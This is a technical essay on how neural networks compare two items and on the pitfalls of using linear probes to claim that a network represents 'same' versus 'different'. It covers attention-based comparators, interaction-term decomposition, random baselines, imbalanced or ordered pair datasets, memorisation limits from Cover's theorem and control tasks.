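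Suppose that the receiving position holds the second item and that the sources are the first item and a background token whose score is always 0. If the first item's score is s, its attention weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + 1).

With the ±1 coding, a head can compare the coloured shapes by using twice the second item's encoding as the query and the first item's encoding as the key. The score is then 4 if both features match, 0 if only one does, and −4 if neither does. These scores give weights of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02, respectively.

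A linear probe can read this weight from the head's output. If one entry of the value vector is 1 for every item and 0 for the background, the same entry of the output equals the attention weight on the first item. A threshold of ¾ then separates "same" from "different". Adding background tokens lowers the weight in both cases but doesn't remove the difference. With a hundred background tokens, the weight is 0.35 for a match and at most 0.01 otherwise.

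The comparison happens in the attention weights. Moving information between positions is not enough to compare the items. If the weight on the first item were always 0.50, the head would add half of that item's value vector to the second item's position regardless of what the second item was, and the result would still be additive.

For the coloured shapes, these comparators give the following values:

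| Quantity | Coding | Same | One feature differs | Both features differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dot product | −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Squared distance | −1 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention weight on the first item | −1 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

### A comparator with four hidden units

The network with four hidden units that Tong and Pehlevan constructed is a variant of the rectified comparator. Its items are random vectors with d entries, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The network joins the two vectors and gives every entry a weight of 1 or −1, so it uses only the sum of each vector's entries. Call these sums s and s′. The hidden units compute ReLU(s + s′), ReLU(−s − s′), ReLU(s − s′) and ReLU(s′ − s). The output layer gives the first two a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −ρ, so the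 output is

|s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|,

and the network answers "same" if this is positive.

When the two items are identical, s equals s′, so the second term is zero and the output is 2|s|. The answer is therefore always correct. The network has no adjustable threshold, so |s + s′| serves as a positive threshold that the difference term must exceed.

For two different items, the answer depends on chance. The sum s + s′ and the difference s − s′ are independent and have the same normal distribution. If |s + s′| and |s − s′| are the coordinates of a point, the direction of that point from the origin is uniformly distributed over a right angle. The network answers correctly when |s + s′| is less than ρ|s − s′|, which happens for a fraction (2/π)·arctan(ρ) of directions. The accuracy does not depend on the number of entries d:

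| Readout ratio ρ | "Same" pairs right | "Different" pairs right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.56 | 100% | 63.7% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

For large ratios, the error on "different" pairs is about 0.64/ρ. At a ratio of 1, the rule amounts to answering "same" when s and s′ have the same sign. This is an XNOR, which is not additive, so the 75% at that ratio matches the ceiling for additive scores only by coincidence.

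### Parallel and antiparallel weights

Tong and Pehlevan call the weights of the first two hidden units parallel, because each unit's weights for the first item point in the same direction as its weights for the second. The other two units have antiparallel weights, which point in opposite directions for the two items. They then asked whether training produces the same structure.

A short calculation shows why a hidden unit's weights for the two items should be parallel or antiparallel. If the ReLU is replaced with a square, a unit with weights v for the first item and v′ for the second has an average output of ‖v + v′‖²/d over "same" pairs and (‖v‖² + ‖v′‖²)/d over "different" pairs. These averages differ by 2v·v′/d. If the total length of the weights is fixed, this difference is largest when v′ = v and most negative when v′ = −v. A unit that counts towards "same" therefore separates the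 classes best with parallel weights, and one that counts towards "different" with antiparallel weights. Tong and Pehlevan proved this for squared units in the limit of infinitely many training items. For ReLUs, they relied on an approximate model of training, which their simulations supported.

Opposite weights can also develop without any labels. Ludueña and Gros (2012), in *A Self-Organized Neural Comparator*, gave a multilayer network pairs of input vectors that either matched or were unrelated. Their learning rule changed each connection to reduce the output, while keeping the total strength of the weights constant so that they could not all shrink to zero. The output for matching inputs is zero when the weights for one input are the negatives of the weights for the other. The network learned to respond weakly to matching pairs and strongly to unrelated ones, including vectors it had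 never received. It could also compare inputs when one was a fixed linear transformation of the other.

In Tong and Pehlevan's trained networks, the average weight on the "different" units was about 1.56 times the average weight on the "same" units. With only four hidden units, this ratio would give a balanced accuracy of 82%. But these networks had 1,024 hidden units, which in effect compare the items along many directions. Averaging over these directions makes the output reliably negative for "different" pairs, as long as the ratio is clearly above 1.

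### How many items a network needs to see

Tong and Pehlevan trained each network on pairs from a fixed set of random vectors, which they call symbols, and tested it on new symbols. The number of training symbols a network needed depended on how much its hidden weights changed during training.

In rich training, the hidden weights change substantially and develop the parallel and antiparallel structure. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for the accuracy on new symbols, which matched their simulations closely. With L ≥ 3 training symbols, the accuracy is

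½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 91% for three symbols, 97% for five and over 99.9% for ten, whatever the dimension of the vectors. Two symbols are too few. The weights still become parallel and antiparallel, but the readout ratio stays near 1, and the predicted accuracy is 75%.

In lazy training, the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values, and the network learns only how to combine the features those weights compute. It can still succeed, because random ReLUs that receive both items respond to some interactions between them. For example, the sum of all entries in the joined vector has twice the variance for "same" pairs as for "different" ones. These differences are weak, so the network needs many examples to use them. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error is at most on the order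 of e^(−L/d²), so the number of symbols needed, L, grows no faster than the square of the dimension, d. In their simulations, lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

The results were similar for two tasks with pictures. In one task, each picture contained two patterns of bits. In the other, it contained two shapes made of five squares each, which counted as the same even if one was rotated. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns or shapes in both tasks and performed better on larger pictures. The exception was a task with photographs, where "same" meant that two pictures belonged to the same category. The richest network did worst on this task, possibly because it overfitted the limited training images, and a slightly less rich one did best.

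### Representing equality and learning it

A network that can represent equality may still fail to learn it. Around 2000, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that standard neural networks could not learn a general rule of identity from examples. In one demonstration, networks learned equality for even numbers written in binary but failed on odd numbers. He concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations for such tasks.

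This failure occurs because the last binary digit of every even number is 0, so the corresponding input was 0 throughout training. Geiger and colleagues explain that backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, never changes the weights on an input that is always 0. When an odd number appears, the network uses weights that still have their random initial values. The problem is worst for "one-hot" encodings, in which each item has its own input, because every new item activates untrained weights.

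Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's result for encodings of this kind but reject his conclusion about networks in general. They trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of random vectors, in which every input is nonzero, and tested it on pairs of vectors absent from training. This is a strict test because the training and test pairs share only the relation. With vectors of 10 entries and 100 hidden units, the network was above chance almost immediately and nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. It learned faster when the vectors were first adjusted to also encode several binary properties.

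In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) trained networks with ten hidden units on pairs of binary vectors. Average accuracy on unseen pairs ranged from 37% to 75%, depending on vector length. It stayed at 50% to 52% even when every test vector had appeared in an unequal pair during training. They then added units that computed |x − y| for each pair of corresponding inputs. With these units in the hidden layer, the network only had to learn to add up their outputs, and accuracy was 100% at every length.

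A follow-up, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019), tested whether other changes would help the plain networks. All of them reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, so they could represent the correct answers there. On short vectors, going from one hidden layer to five raised accuracy on unseen pairs only from 55% to 61%. Widening the hidden layer had no clear effect, and coding the inputs as −1 and 1 raised accuracy from 55% to 58%. The paper also tested the difference units on parity, where accuracy was only 62%, compared with 100% on equality. The sum of the units is the number of mismatches. One threshold on that sum is enough to decide equality, but parity also requires telling odd sums from even ones.

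Differences in training are a more likely explanation for these failures than the binary inputs. Geiger and colleagues gave their network new pairs throughout and searched over several training settings, while Weyde and Kopparti repeated a fixed set of pairs for 20 rounds. Their networks' hidden weights may also have changed too little to develop antiparallel structure, although the paper did not measure this. The explanation for Marcus's result does not apply here, because every input in random binary vectors takes both values during training. Binary inputs alone do not prevent learning either, since Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks learned to compare new patterns of bits.

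## What successful decoding shows, step by step

Very little nonlinear computation makes equality decodable, so a network can produce the signal without doing anything that we would ordinarily call comparing. When a linear probe separates "same" from "different", a researcher might draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The activations contain an interaction term.
2. The network computes sameness, as opposed to mixing the two items in some way that happens to reveal it.
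3. The signal has content invariance, so one direction marks "same" whatever the items look like.
4. The network uses the signal to produce its output.

If the experiment is soundly designed, the probe's accuracy alone proves that there is an interaction term. Showing that the network computes sameness also requires a comparison with untrained networks. Showing that the result is content-invariant requires a test on held-out items, and showing that the network uses it requires an intervention on the network.

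### The interaction term

Take a complete design, and let h(x, y) be the activations that the network produces for the pair (x, y). They split exactly into four parts:

h(x, y) = μ + α(x) + β(y) + γ(x, y).

Here μ is the average over all pairs. α(x) is the average over the pairs with x in first position, minus μ, and β(y) is the average over the pairs with y in second position, minus μ. The interaction term, γ(x, y), is what remains. By these definitions, α and β average to zero over the items, and γ averages to zero over every row and column of the table of pairs. If the encodings are separate, γ is zero for every pair.

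Statisticians call this the functional analysis of variance. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Their prompts mention a conference between two months, such as January and March, and ask the model to continue "This is the same time as between May and". They vary the three months independently and split the activations at the last token into a part for each month, a part for each pair of months and a part for all three. In neuroscience, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* similarly looks for components tied to particular task variables in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to report whether two squares appeared in the same place or in opposite places.

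The difference between the class means comes entirely from γ. Item frequencies are equal in the two classes, so α and β average to zero in both. The mean of the "same" pairs is then μ plus the average of γ(x, x). Call this average γ_same. Since γ sums to zero over the whole table, its average over the n(n − 1) "different" pairs is −γ_same/(n − 1). The class means therefore differ by

γ_same × n/(n − 1).

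Training a linear probe improves on a constant output only if the class means differ, so on a complete design the probe can learn only from γ.

Arora and colleagues prove a finer version of this result. Across all prompts in which the first two months are a given number of months apart, the average activation minus the overall average equals the average interaction term for those two months. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction vectors had an average length of 7.4 when the first two months were identical (zero months apart) and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise.

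### Subtracting the additive part

With this decomposition, we can test directly for an interaction term by subtracting μ + α(x) + β(y) from the activations and training the probe on what is left.

Return to the four coloured shapes, whose joined vector has four entries, and add a match unit that is 1 for "same" pairs and 0 for "different" ones. The average of this unit is ¼ in every row and every column, so it contributes nothing to α or β. Two of the sixteen pairs split as follows:

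| Part | Red circle, red circle | Red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
| h | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| μ | (½, ½, ½, ½, ¼) | (½, ½, ½, ½, ¼) |
| α | (−½, −½, 0, 0, 0) | (−½, −½, 0, 0, 0) |
| β | (0, 0, −½, −½, 0) | (0, 0, ½, ½, 0) |
| γ | (0, 0, 0, 0, ¾) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −¼) |

The residual in the match unit is ¾ for every "same" pair and −¼ for every "different" pair, so the class means differ by 1. Without the match unit, the residuals would be zero for all sixteen pairs.

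This test can detect interactions that an ordinary linear probe misses. Suppose the network has no separate match unit but adds the match value to the first item's colour entry. Two red circles then give (1, 0, 0, 0), and so does a blue circle followed by a red circle. No classifier can distinguish these two pairs using the raw activations. The residuals still differ, because the researcher knows which items were in each pair and can subtract the right α and β. A later layer does not have this information. Success on the residuals therefore proves that an interaction term exists, but only success on the raw activations shows that a weighted sum could read sameness from them.

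The additive part should be computed from different recordings than those the probe reads, such as recordings of the same pairs in other sentences. Otherwise, subtracting it can leak the answer. Every row of γ sums to zero, so the residual for (x, x) is minus the sum of the residuals for x with all its other partners. A probe that has learned to label those other pairs "different" can then classify (x, x) correctly even if the residuals are pure noise.

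### Could the probe's training supply the comparison?

The researcher's labels mark which pairs match, but they only determine the probe's weights, and no choice of weights lets a linear probe read equality from separate encodings. The labels therefore cannot supply the comparison. A probe with a hidden layer, however, could learn to compute |x − y| itself, so its success would not show that the activations contain an interaction term.

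Linearity does not remove the worry completely, because a linear probe can construct sameness by adding up units that each detect only one kind of matching pair. Imagine four units, each of which is 1 for a different pair: two red circles, two red squares, two blue circles or two blue squares. No single unit represents sameness, but their sum equals the match unit. A real layer has thousands of activations and may contain many such units, and training the probe will find a weighted sum that works. The network must have computed the interactions between the two items, but the probe may have combined them into "same".

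### From an interaction to a computation of sameness

A linear probe can decode sameness perfectly even if the only combination of items the network detects is a pair of blue ones. Suppose each item is just a colour, with red as 0 and blue as 1, and the network encodes the two colours as x and y. It also has a unit v that is 1 only when both items are blue, so v equals xy. The XNOR of the colours, which is 1 when they match, is then the weighted sum 1 − x − y + 2v, which a linear probe can compute.

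With two items, every interaction has this effect. The rows and columns of γ must average to zero, so γ has one value for both "same" pairs and the opposite value for both "different" pairs. With four items, an activation's interaction term can combine (4 − 1)² = 9 independent patterns, only one of which is sameness. Using more items therefore makes it easier to distinguish sameness from other interactions.

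*Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) provides an example with two values. The prompts state facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and ask for one person's colour. In three small language models, the interaction between the two colours made up 9% to 22% of the variation due to colour near the end of the prompt in an early layer, and 49% to 82% in a middle layer. By the arithmetic above, this interaction is a same-different signal whatever the models are doing. Yet the task requires no comparison, since the answer is the colour of the person in the question.

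Shu then applied the direction found with two values to a complete design with three, after subtracting the average activations of each group of prompts. Balanced accuracy was 99.8% for Qwen2.5 and 99.9% for Llama 3.2, far above the 75% ceiling for additive scores. These two models therefore have an interaction term that follows sameness closely across three values. GPT-2 reached only 66.9%, which an additive score could reach.

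A signal like this may be a side effect of other processing. One commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that models compute each feature slightly differently when another is present, which would let a probe recover the XOR of the two.

The basic check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is no evidence that the original network learned to compute sameness. The comparison also has to be fair, because the probe's settings can favor one network. Kutluozen and colleagues used linear probes to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from a vision transformer. Probes on the pretrained network explained 88% of the variance in position. Probes on a random network explained 33% with the same fixed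 penalty on large weights, but 66% when cross-validation chose the penalty. The fixed penalty put the random network at a disadvantage because its useful activations varied less.

A trained network that beats the random one may still have learned its interactions for a purpose other than comparison. Arora and colleagues tested this with control prompts, one of which listed three talks with their months and asked only for the month of the second talk. The interaction between two months could still depend mainly on how far apart they were, although the interaction accounted for little of the total variation. Having both months in the prompt was enough to produce an organised interaction. Control tasks that need no comparison are therefore useful alongside random networks.

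### From known items to new ones

The four units that each detect one matching pair also show why a probe needs to be tested on held-out items. Suppose that the probe trains only on pairs made from red circles, red squares and blue circles. The unit for two blue squares is then 0 in every training pair, so nothing in training leads the probe to give it any weight. When two blue squares appear, none of the units that the probe learned to associate with "same" is active, so it outputs "different". Holding out pairs but not items would be a weaker test, because the probe could learn about each item from its other pairs.

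Shu's results show that success depends on what changes between training and testing. A single direction, found with one set of names, accounted for 80% to 89% of the interaction's squared length in sentences with new names. But the colours being compared stayed the same, so this does not establish content invariance, and the test with three values is more informative. In a further test, different words stood for the same value, and balanced accuracy fell to 50% for GPT-2, 58% for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Llama 3.2. The direction therefore seems to depend largely on repetition of the same word, with at most a weak signal for shared meaning.

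Probes can transfer somewhat even when the network is untrained, so this test needs an untrained baseline too. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained position probes on one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 for the pretrained network and 0.23 for the untrained one.

### From a signal to its use

Even a content-invariant match unit has no effect on the output if every later layer gives it a weight of zero, yet a probe would decode it just as well. To find out whether the network uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

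Arora and colleagues did this by subtracting one interaction term at a time from the last token's activations. Removing the interaction between the first and second months around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, as expected, because the model has to work out the interval between those months. Removing the interaction between the first and third months had little effect at any layer. Yet at layer 15 the average length of that interaction was 6.4 for identical months and at most 3.2 for any others. The model's activations therefore indicated whether the first and third months matched, but its answers hardly depended on that signal.

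How a model uses the signal can also vary with the prompt. Shu strengthened the same-different signal in Qwen2.5 by adding a fixed vector for matching colours and subtracting it for different ones. When the two people had different colours, this moved the model towards the correct answer in one set of prompts and away from it in another. Shu attributes the reversal to differences in how sensitive later computations are to the vector. We therefore can't infer a direction's effect on one kind of prompt from an intervention on another. The effect can also depend on the layer. Lepori and colleagues found that a probe for sameness remained accurate in layers where intervening along its direction no longer worked.

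### What "prior" means, and what a layer curve can locate

In the claim that a successful probe reveals a prior relational computation, "prior" refers to order within the network. If the activations at layer 10 contain an interaction term, then some nonlinear mixing of the two items took place at or before layer 10. The mixing may even have happened before the input reached the network, for instance if a caption already contains the word "identical". An image of two non-overlapping objects at fixed positions on a white background rules this out, because its pixel values are the sum of a background and a separate part for each object. Any interaction term must then come from the network.

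A probe's success at layer 10 doesn't show which earlier layer mixed the two encodings. Transformer layers add their output to their input, so a match signal from layer 3 can still be readable at layer 10. The probe's success also doesn't show which component compared the encodings. The comparison may have happened in the attention weights, or in ReLU units after attention brought the two encodings together.

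If we probe every layer, the first one with high accuracy is the latest point at which the mixing could have happened. It may have happened earlier at a token the probe does not read, with attention in a later layer moving the result to the probed token. Or the interaction may already have been present in a form that no linear probe can read, as when the match value was added to the colour entry. Testing the residuals at every token helps with both problems. If γ is zero at every token after layer 4 and nonzero after layer 5, layer 5 created the interaction. In a trained transformer, γ is unlikely to be exactly zero once attention has mixed the tokens, so a plot of γ by layer will usually show where the interaction grows rather than where it begins.

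A curve also cannot show whether one signal causes another. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the share of the variation explained by the interaction between the first two months peaked at layer 15. The three-way interaction, which by then reflected the answer, grew sharply around layer 18. This order suggests that the model used the earlier signal to build the later one, but the two could have developed independently. To test this, the researchers removed the two-month interaction at layer 15 and let the model continue. The three-way interaction then did not make its usual rise at layer 18.

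## Errors in data and probe design that make equality decodable

A successful probe is evidence of an interaction term only if the experiment is sound. With badly chosen pairs, a linear probe can reach 100% accuracy on separate encodings. It can also succeed because it memorised the pairs, or because the researcher compared the two encodings while preparing the probe's input.

### Unequal item frequencies

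In a complete design, every item makes up the same share of the "same" pairs as of the "different" pairs. Smaller samples often lack this balance. Suppose that a test set of coloured shapes contains these twenty pairs:

| Pair | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | same | 4 |
| Two red squares | same | 4 |
| Two blue circles | same | 1 |
| Two blue squares | same | 1 |
| A red circle and a red square | different | 2 |
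| A blue circle and a blue square | different | 8 |

In the toy encoding, suppose a probe has a weight of −1 on the first item's colour, zero weights elsewhere and a threshold of −½. It outputs "same" whenever the first item is red, which is correct for eight of the ten "same" pairs, and it classifies eight of the ten "different" pairs correctly. Its balanced accuracy of 80% exceeds the 75% ceiling because that ceiling holds only for a complete design.

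Larger imbalances can arise from how a researcher collects the items. A collection might have one photograph each of sixteen people and a second photograph of only four of them. All "same" pairs then come from those four people, while "different" pairs may come from all sixteen. An additive score can give one point for each photograph in a pair that shows one of the four, with a total of two classified as "same". This gets every "same" pair right and only 12 of the 240 possible "different" pairs wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 97.5%.

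The same problem occurs in research on word pairs, in detecting hypernymy, the relation between a word and its category, such as "dog" and "animal". *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) describes a training set that contains dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal as positive examples. A classifier can learn from these pairs to answer "yes" whenever the second word is "animal", which is usually called lexical memorization. *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that such a model could accept screen–animal as readily as dog–animal.

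Using each word only once does not fully solve the problem. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) discusses a dataset in which every word occurs once in each position. The paper's experiments suggest that classifiers may learn which regions of the embedding space contain typical category words, without memorising the words. Similarly, if most "same" pairs show animals and most "different" pairs show tools, a probe for sameness can learn to recognise animals, and it will also succeed on animals that were not in its training set. Testing on held-out items therefore does not remove this error, so the researcher has to equalise the item frequencies between the classes.

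The frequencies must be equal within the training set, and a random split can make them unequal. Suppose a researcher starts with a complete design and holds out the pair of two red circles. Red circles then appear only in "different" pairs during training, so the probe learns to associate them with "different" and tends to get the held-out pair wrong. Accuracy on separate encodings can then fall well below 50%, which is a useful warning sign.

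### Pairs listed in one order

A second error is always putting the two items of a "different" pair in the same order. Python's `itertools.combinations`, for example, returns each pair once, with the item listed earlier in first position. If the coloured shapes are in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square, the sample contains only the six "different" pairs above the diagonal of the earlier score table. The ranking rule scores these pairs from −1 to −3 and every "same" pair 0, so a threshold of −½ classifies all ten pairs correctly.

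Testing on held-out items may not reveal this error either. If the list is alphabetical and the encodings contain information about spelling, the probe may be able to rank words it has never seen. Including both orders of every "different" pair removes the shortcut.

Each "different" pair (x, y) in a sample can be drawn as an arrow from x to y. When the sample also includes the "same" pair for every item, an additive score can separate the two classes perfectly if and only if no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

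To see that a loop makes separation impossible, suppose that the arrows run x₁ → x₂ → … → x_k → x₁. The scores of these k "different" pairs add up to

[a(x₁) + c(x₂)] + [a(x₂) + c(x₃)] + … + [a(x_k) + c(x₁)].

Each item contributes its value of a once and its value of c once, so the k "same" pairs of these items have the same total as the k "different" pairs. No threshold can therefore separate the classes. The earlier argument about four pairs is the case k = 2.

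Now suppose there is no loop. Then some item has no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise we could keep following arrows backwards and, with finitely many items, would eventually revisit one, completing a loop. We give this item rank 1, remove it and its arrows, and repeat with the remaining items and the next rank. Every arrow then runs from a lower rank to a higher one. The additive score r(x) − r(y) is 0 for every "same" pair and at most −1 for every "different" pair, so a threshold of −½ separates them.

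Reversing a single pair can determine whether equality is decodable. The arrows from red circle to red square, from red square to blue circle and from red circle to blue circle form no loop, so an additive score can separate these pairs from the "same" pairs. Reversing the last arrow creates a loop of three items, and no additive score can then classify every pair correctly.

The condition is easier to meet if the sample lacks the "same" pair for some item, because an additive score can give that item very low values in both positions and so label every pair containing it "different". Then only loops in which every item has a "same" pair matter.

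Equal item frequencies, by contrast, guarantee a loop because each item has as many arrows pointing to it as away from it. A path can therefore always continue until it reaches an item for the second time.

### Why sparse samples are easy to separate

Small random samples often contain no loops. With n items and m random "different" pairs, the expected number of loops through k items is about (m/n)^k / k. For 500 items and 250 "different" pairs, m/n is ½, and summing over k ≥ 2 gives about 0.19 expected loops. The chance of having none is about e^(−0.19), or 82%.

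Larger samples usually contain loops, but an additive score can still do very well on them, because removing one arrow from each loop leaves a sample that the ranking method can separate. If each of the 500 items comes first in one "same" pair and in one "different" pair with a random partner, the arrows form about three loops on average, so some additive score makes only about three errors on the 1,000 pairs.

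A linear probe can use such a score if its weights can assign any number to any item. This is possible when the items' encodings are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are fewer items than activations. High training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe reads equality. The numbers fit chance patterns in the training sample, and on new "different" pairs with the items in random order they are right only about half the time. But if the researcher orders the items within every pair by one consistent rule, the same numbers also work on the test pairs.

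The researcher can avoid much of this problem by taking the partners from a shuffled copy of the item list, reshuffled if any item is paired with itself. Every item then appears once in each position in both classes, so the class means are equal and logistic regression does best with a constant output. With 500 items, some additive score still misclassifies only about six of the 1,000 pairs on average. Logistic regression will not learn this score, but a training method that maximises accuracy directly might.

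### Memorising pairs

A probe can also learn the label of each pair individually if the activations have enough dimensions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a weighted sum can divide p points in N dimensions into two classes. He assumed that the points are in general position, so that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, and that the boundary passes through the origin. The number of possible divisions is then

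C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take any division of the first p points. If a boundary that produces this division can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old division gives rise to two new ones. If no such boundary exists, the old division gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) of the old divisions give rise to two. Therefore

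C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

We can check the formula on the XOR square. A threshold acts like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the four corners are points in three dimensions. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions, and the two missing ones are XOR and XNOR.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^p, the number of possible labellings, so a weighted sum can produce all of them. At twice as many points as dimensions, it can produce exactly half of them, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) also shows. A complete design with 16 items has 256 pairs, and many transformers have 768 activations per token. If the 256 activation vectors are in general position, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling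 of the pairs, including the same-different labels.

Separate encodings are never in general position. The joined vectors for (x, x) and (y, y) have the same sum as those for (x, y) and (y, x), so these four vectors are linearly dependent in any number of dimensions. With the constant input included, all 256 vectors lie in a space of at most 31 dimensions, one for the constant and 15 for each position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to points with such dependencies. By its bound, a linear probe can produce fewer than C(256, 31) labellings, or fewer than one in 10³⁷ of all labellings. The proof about four pairs shows that the same-different labelling is not among them.

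Even a small interaction between the items removes this protection. If a tiny random vector, fixed for each pair, is added to that pair's activations, the 256 activation vectors become linearly independent with probability 1, and the probe can fit any labelling. Making the interaction a thousand times smaller only makes the required weights about a thousand times larger, so a strong penalty on large weights can limit memorisation. Almost any nonlinear layer that receives both items will produce some interaction, even if that interaction is unrelated to comparing them.

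Fitting the labels in this way is little evidence that a probe will classify new pairs correctly. Cover calls the label of a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training labels can put the point on either side. With 256 pairs in 768 dimensions, the label of every new point in general position is ambiguous. For large dimensions, Häberle and Bölcskei give the probability of ambiguity under Cover's assumptions as 1 when there are at most two training points per dimension, and 1/(β − 1) when there are β > 2 points per dimension. With five points per dimension, a quarter of new labels are still ambiguous. Cover's calculation leaves out clustering in the data and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes, both of which can help a real probe generalise.

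### Held-out items

The simplest mistake is to test a probe on new recordings of the pairs it was trained on, such as the same two words in another sentence. A probe that has memorised the 256 pairs could then score 100%. Holding out pairs is better, but a held-out pair may closely resemble a training pair. If the network ignores the order of the items, the activations for (x, y) are almost the same as those for (y, x). Memorised interactions don't help with held-out items, because no training pair contains them.

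Holding out items means discarding many pairs. Splitting 16 items into 12 for training and 4 for testing gives 144 training pairs and 16 test pairs, and the researcher has to discard the 96 pairs that mix the two. When Shwartz and colleagues divided their word pairs so that no word appeared in more than one part, the dataset shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. They used a validation set to choose the model's settings, and when it shared words with the training set, tuning favoured settings that encouraged memorisation, so they gave it its own vocabulary. A researcher who chooses a probe's weight penalty using validation pairs that share items with the training set runs the same risk.

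Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, took a similar precaution with a different relation. Zhou made two versions of each of 355 construction scenes, one with a worker near an excavator and one with the same worker farther away, and used linear probes on a vision-language model to distinguish near from far. In five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, Zhou kept both versions of a scene in the same fold, so no probe was tested on a scene it had trained on. Each scene also appeared once in each class, so recognising a scene could not reveal the label.

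A probe on the best layer of Qwen2.5-VL reached an AUROC of 0.823 on the held-out scenes but only 0.521, barely better than guessing, on unedited photographs. The photographs differed from the edited scenes in many ways, including the number of workers and the viewpoint. Good results on held-out items from one source therefore do not show that a probe works on items from another.

### Control labels

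Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on arbitrary labels. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

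They also tested a task about pairs, in which the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random rule: choose itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. The bilinear probe for this task multiplies activations of one word by activations of the other. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results with default settings were:

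| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Grammatical dependency | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | Grammatical dependency | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The linear probe memorised much less than the probe with a hidden layer, but its control-task accuracy of 71.2% is still high for 45 possible tags. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). If a probe for sameness is most accurate at one layer, the reason could likewise be that it can identify items more easily at that layer.

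A researcher can adapt the method to sameness by assigning each item a random partner and labelling a pair "match" only if the second item is the first item's partner. If each item is the partner of exactly one other item, the control task has the same class sizes and item frequencies as the same-different task. A probe that learns random partners as easily as it learns sameness may well be memorising pairs. This control is useful only for items that appear in training, because a probe has no way to predict a new item's random partner.

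*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's are too unlike real tasks, because the best model for their control only memorises tags and guesses the most frequent one for unknown words. High control accuracy therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not whether it did so on the real task. For equality, testing the probe on held-out items checks this more directly.

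### Probes that compare the items themselves

Some linear probes receive inputs that already compare the two items. SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings, represents a pair of sentences by the absolute difference |u − v| and the elementwise product of their embeddings u and v. A linear probe can detect equality from |u − v| just as it could from pairs of rectified units, even if u and v are the raw pixels of two images. A probe that weights all entries of the elementwise product equally computes the dot product, which detects equality if all encodings have the same length. Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths, detects equality if different items have encodings that point in different directions.

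The plain difference u − v is safe, because it still gives an additive score. Taking the absolute value is what introduces the interaction.

Multiplicative features are useful when the goal is an accurate classifier. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) describes evidence that classifiers using joined or subtracted word vectors learn only whether each word suits its position. It adds multiplicative features so that the classifier can respond to the relation between the words. In a probing experiment, however, these features let the probe itself make the comparison that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

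Pooling, which combines several vectors into one, can introduce a comparison less visibly. Average pooling is linear and therefore safe. Max pooling, which keeps the larger of each two corresponding entries, is not, because

max(u, v) = ½(u + v + |u − v|).

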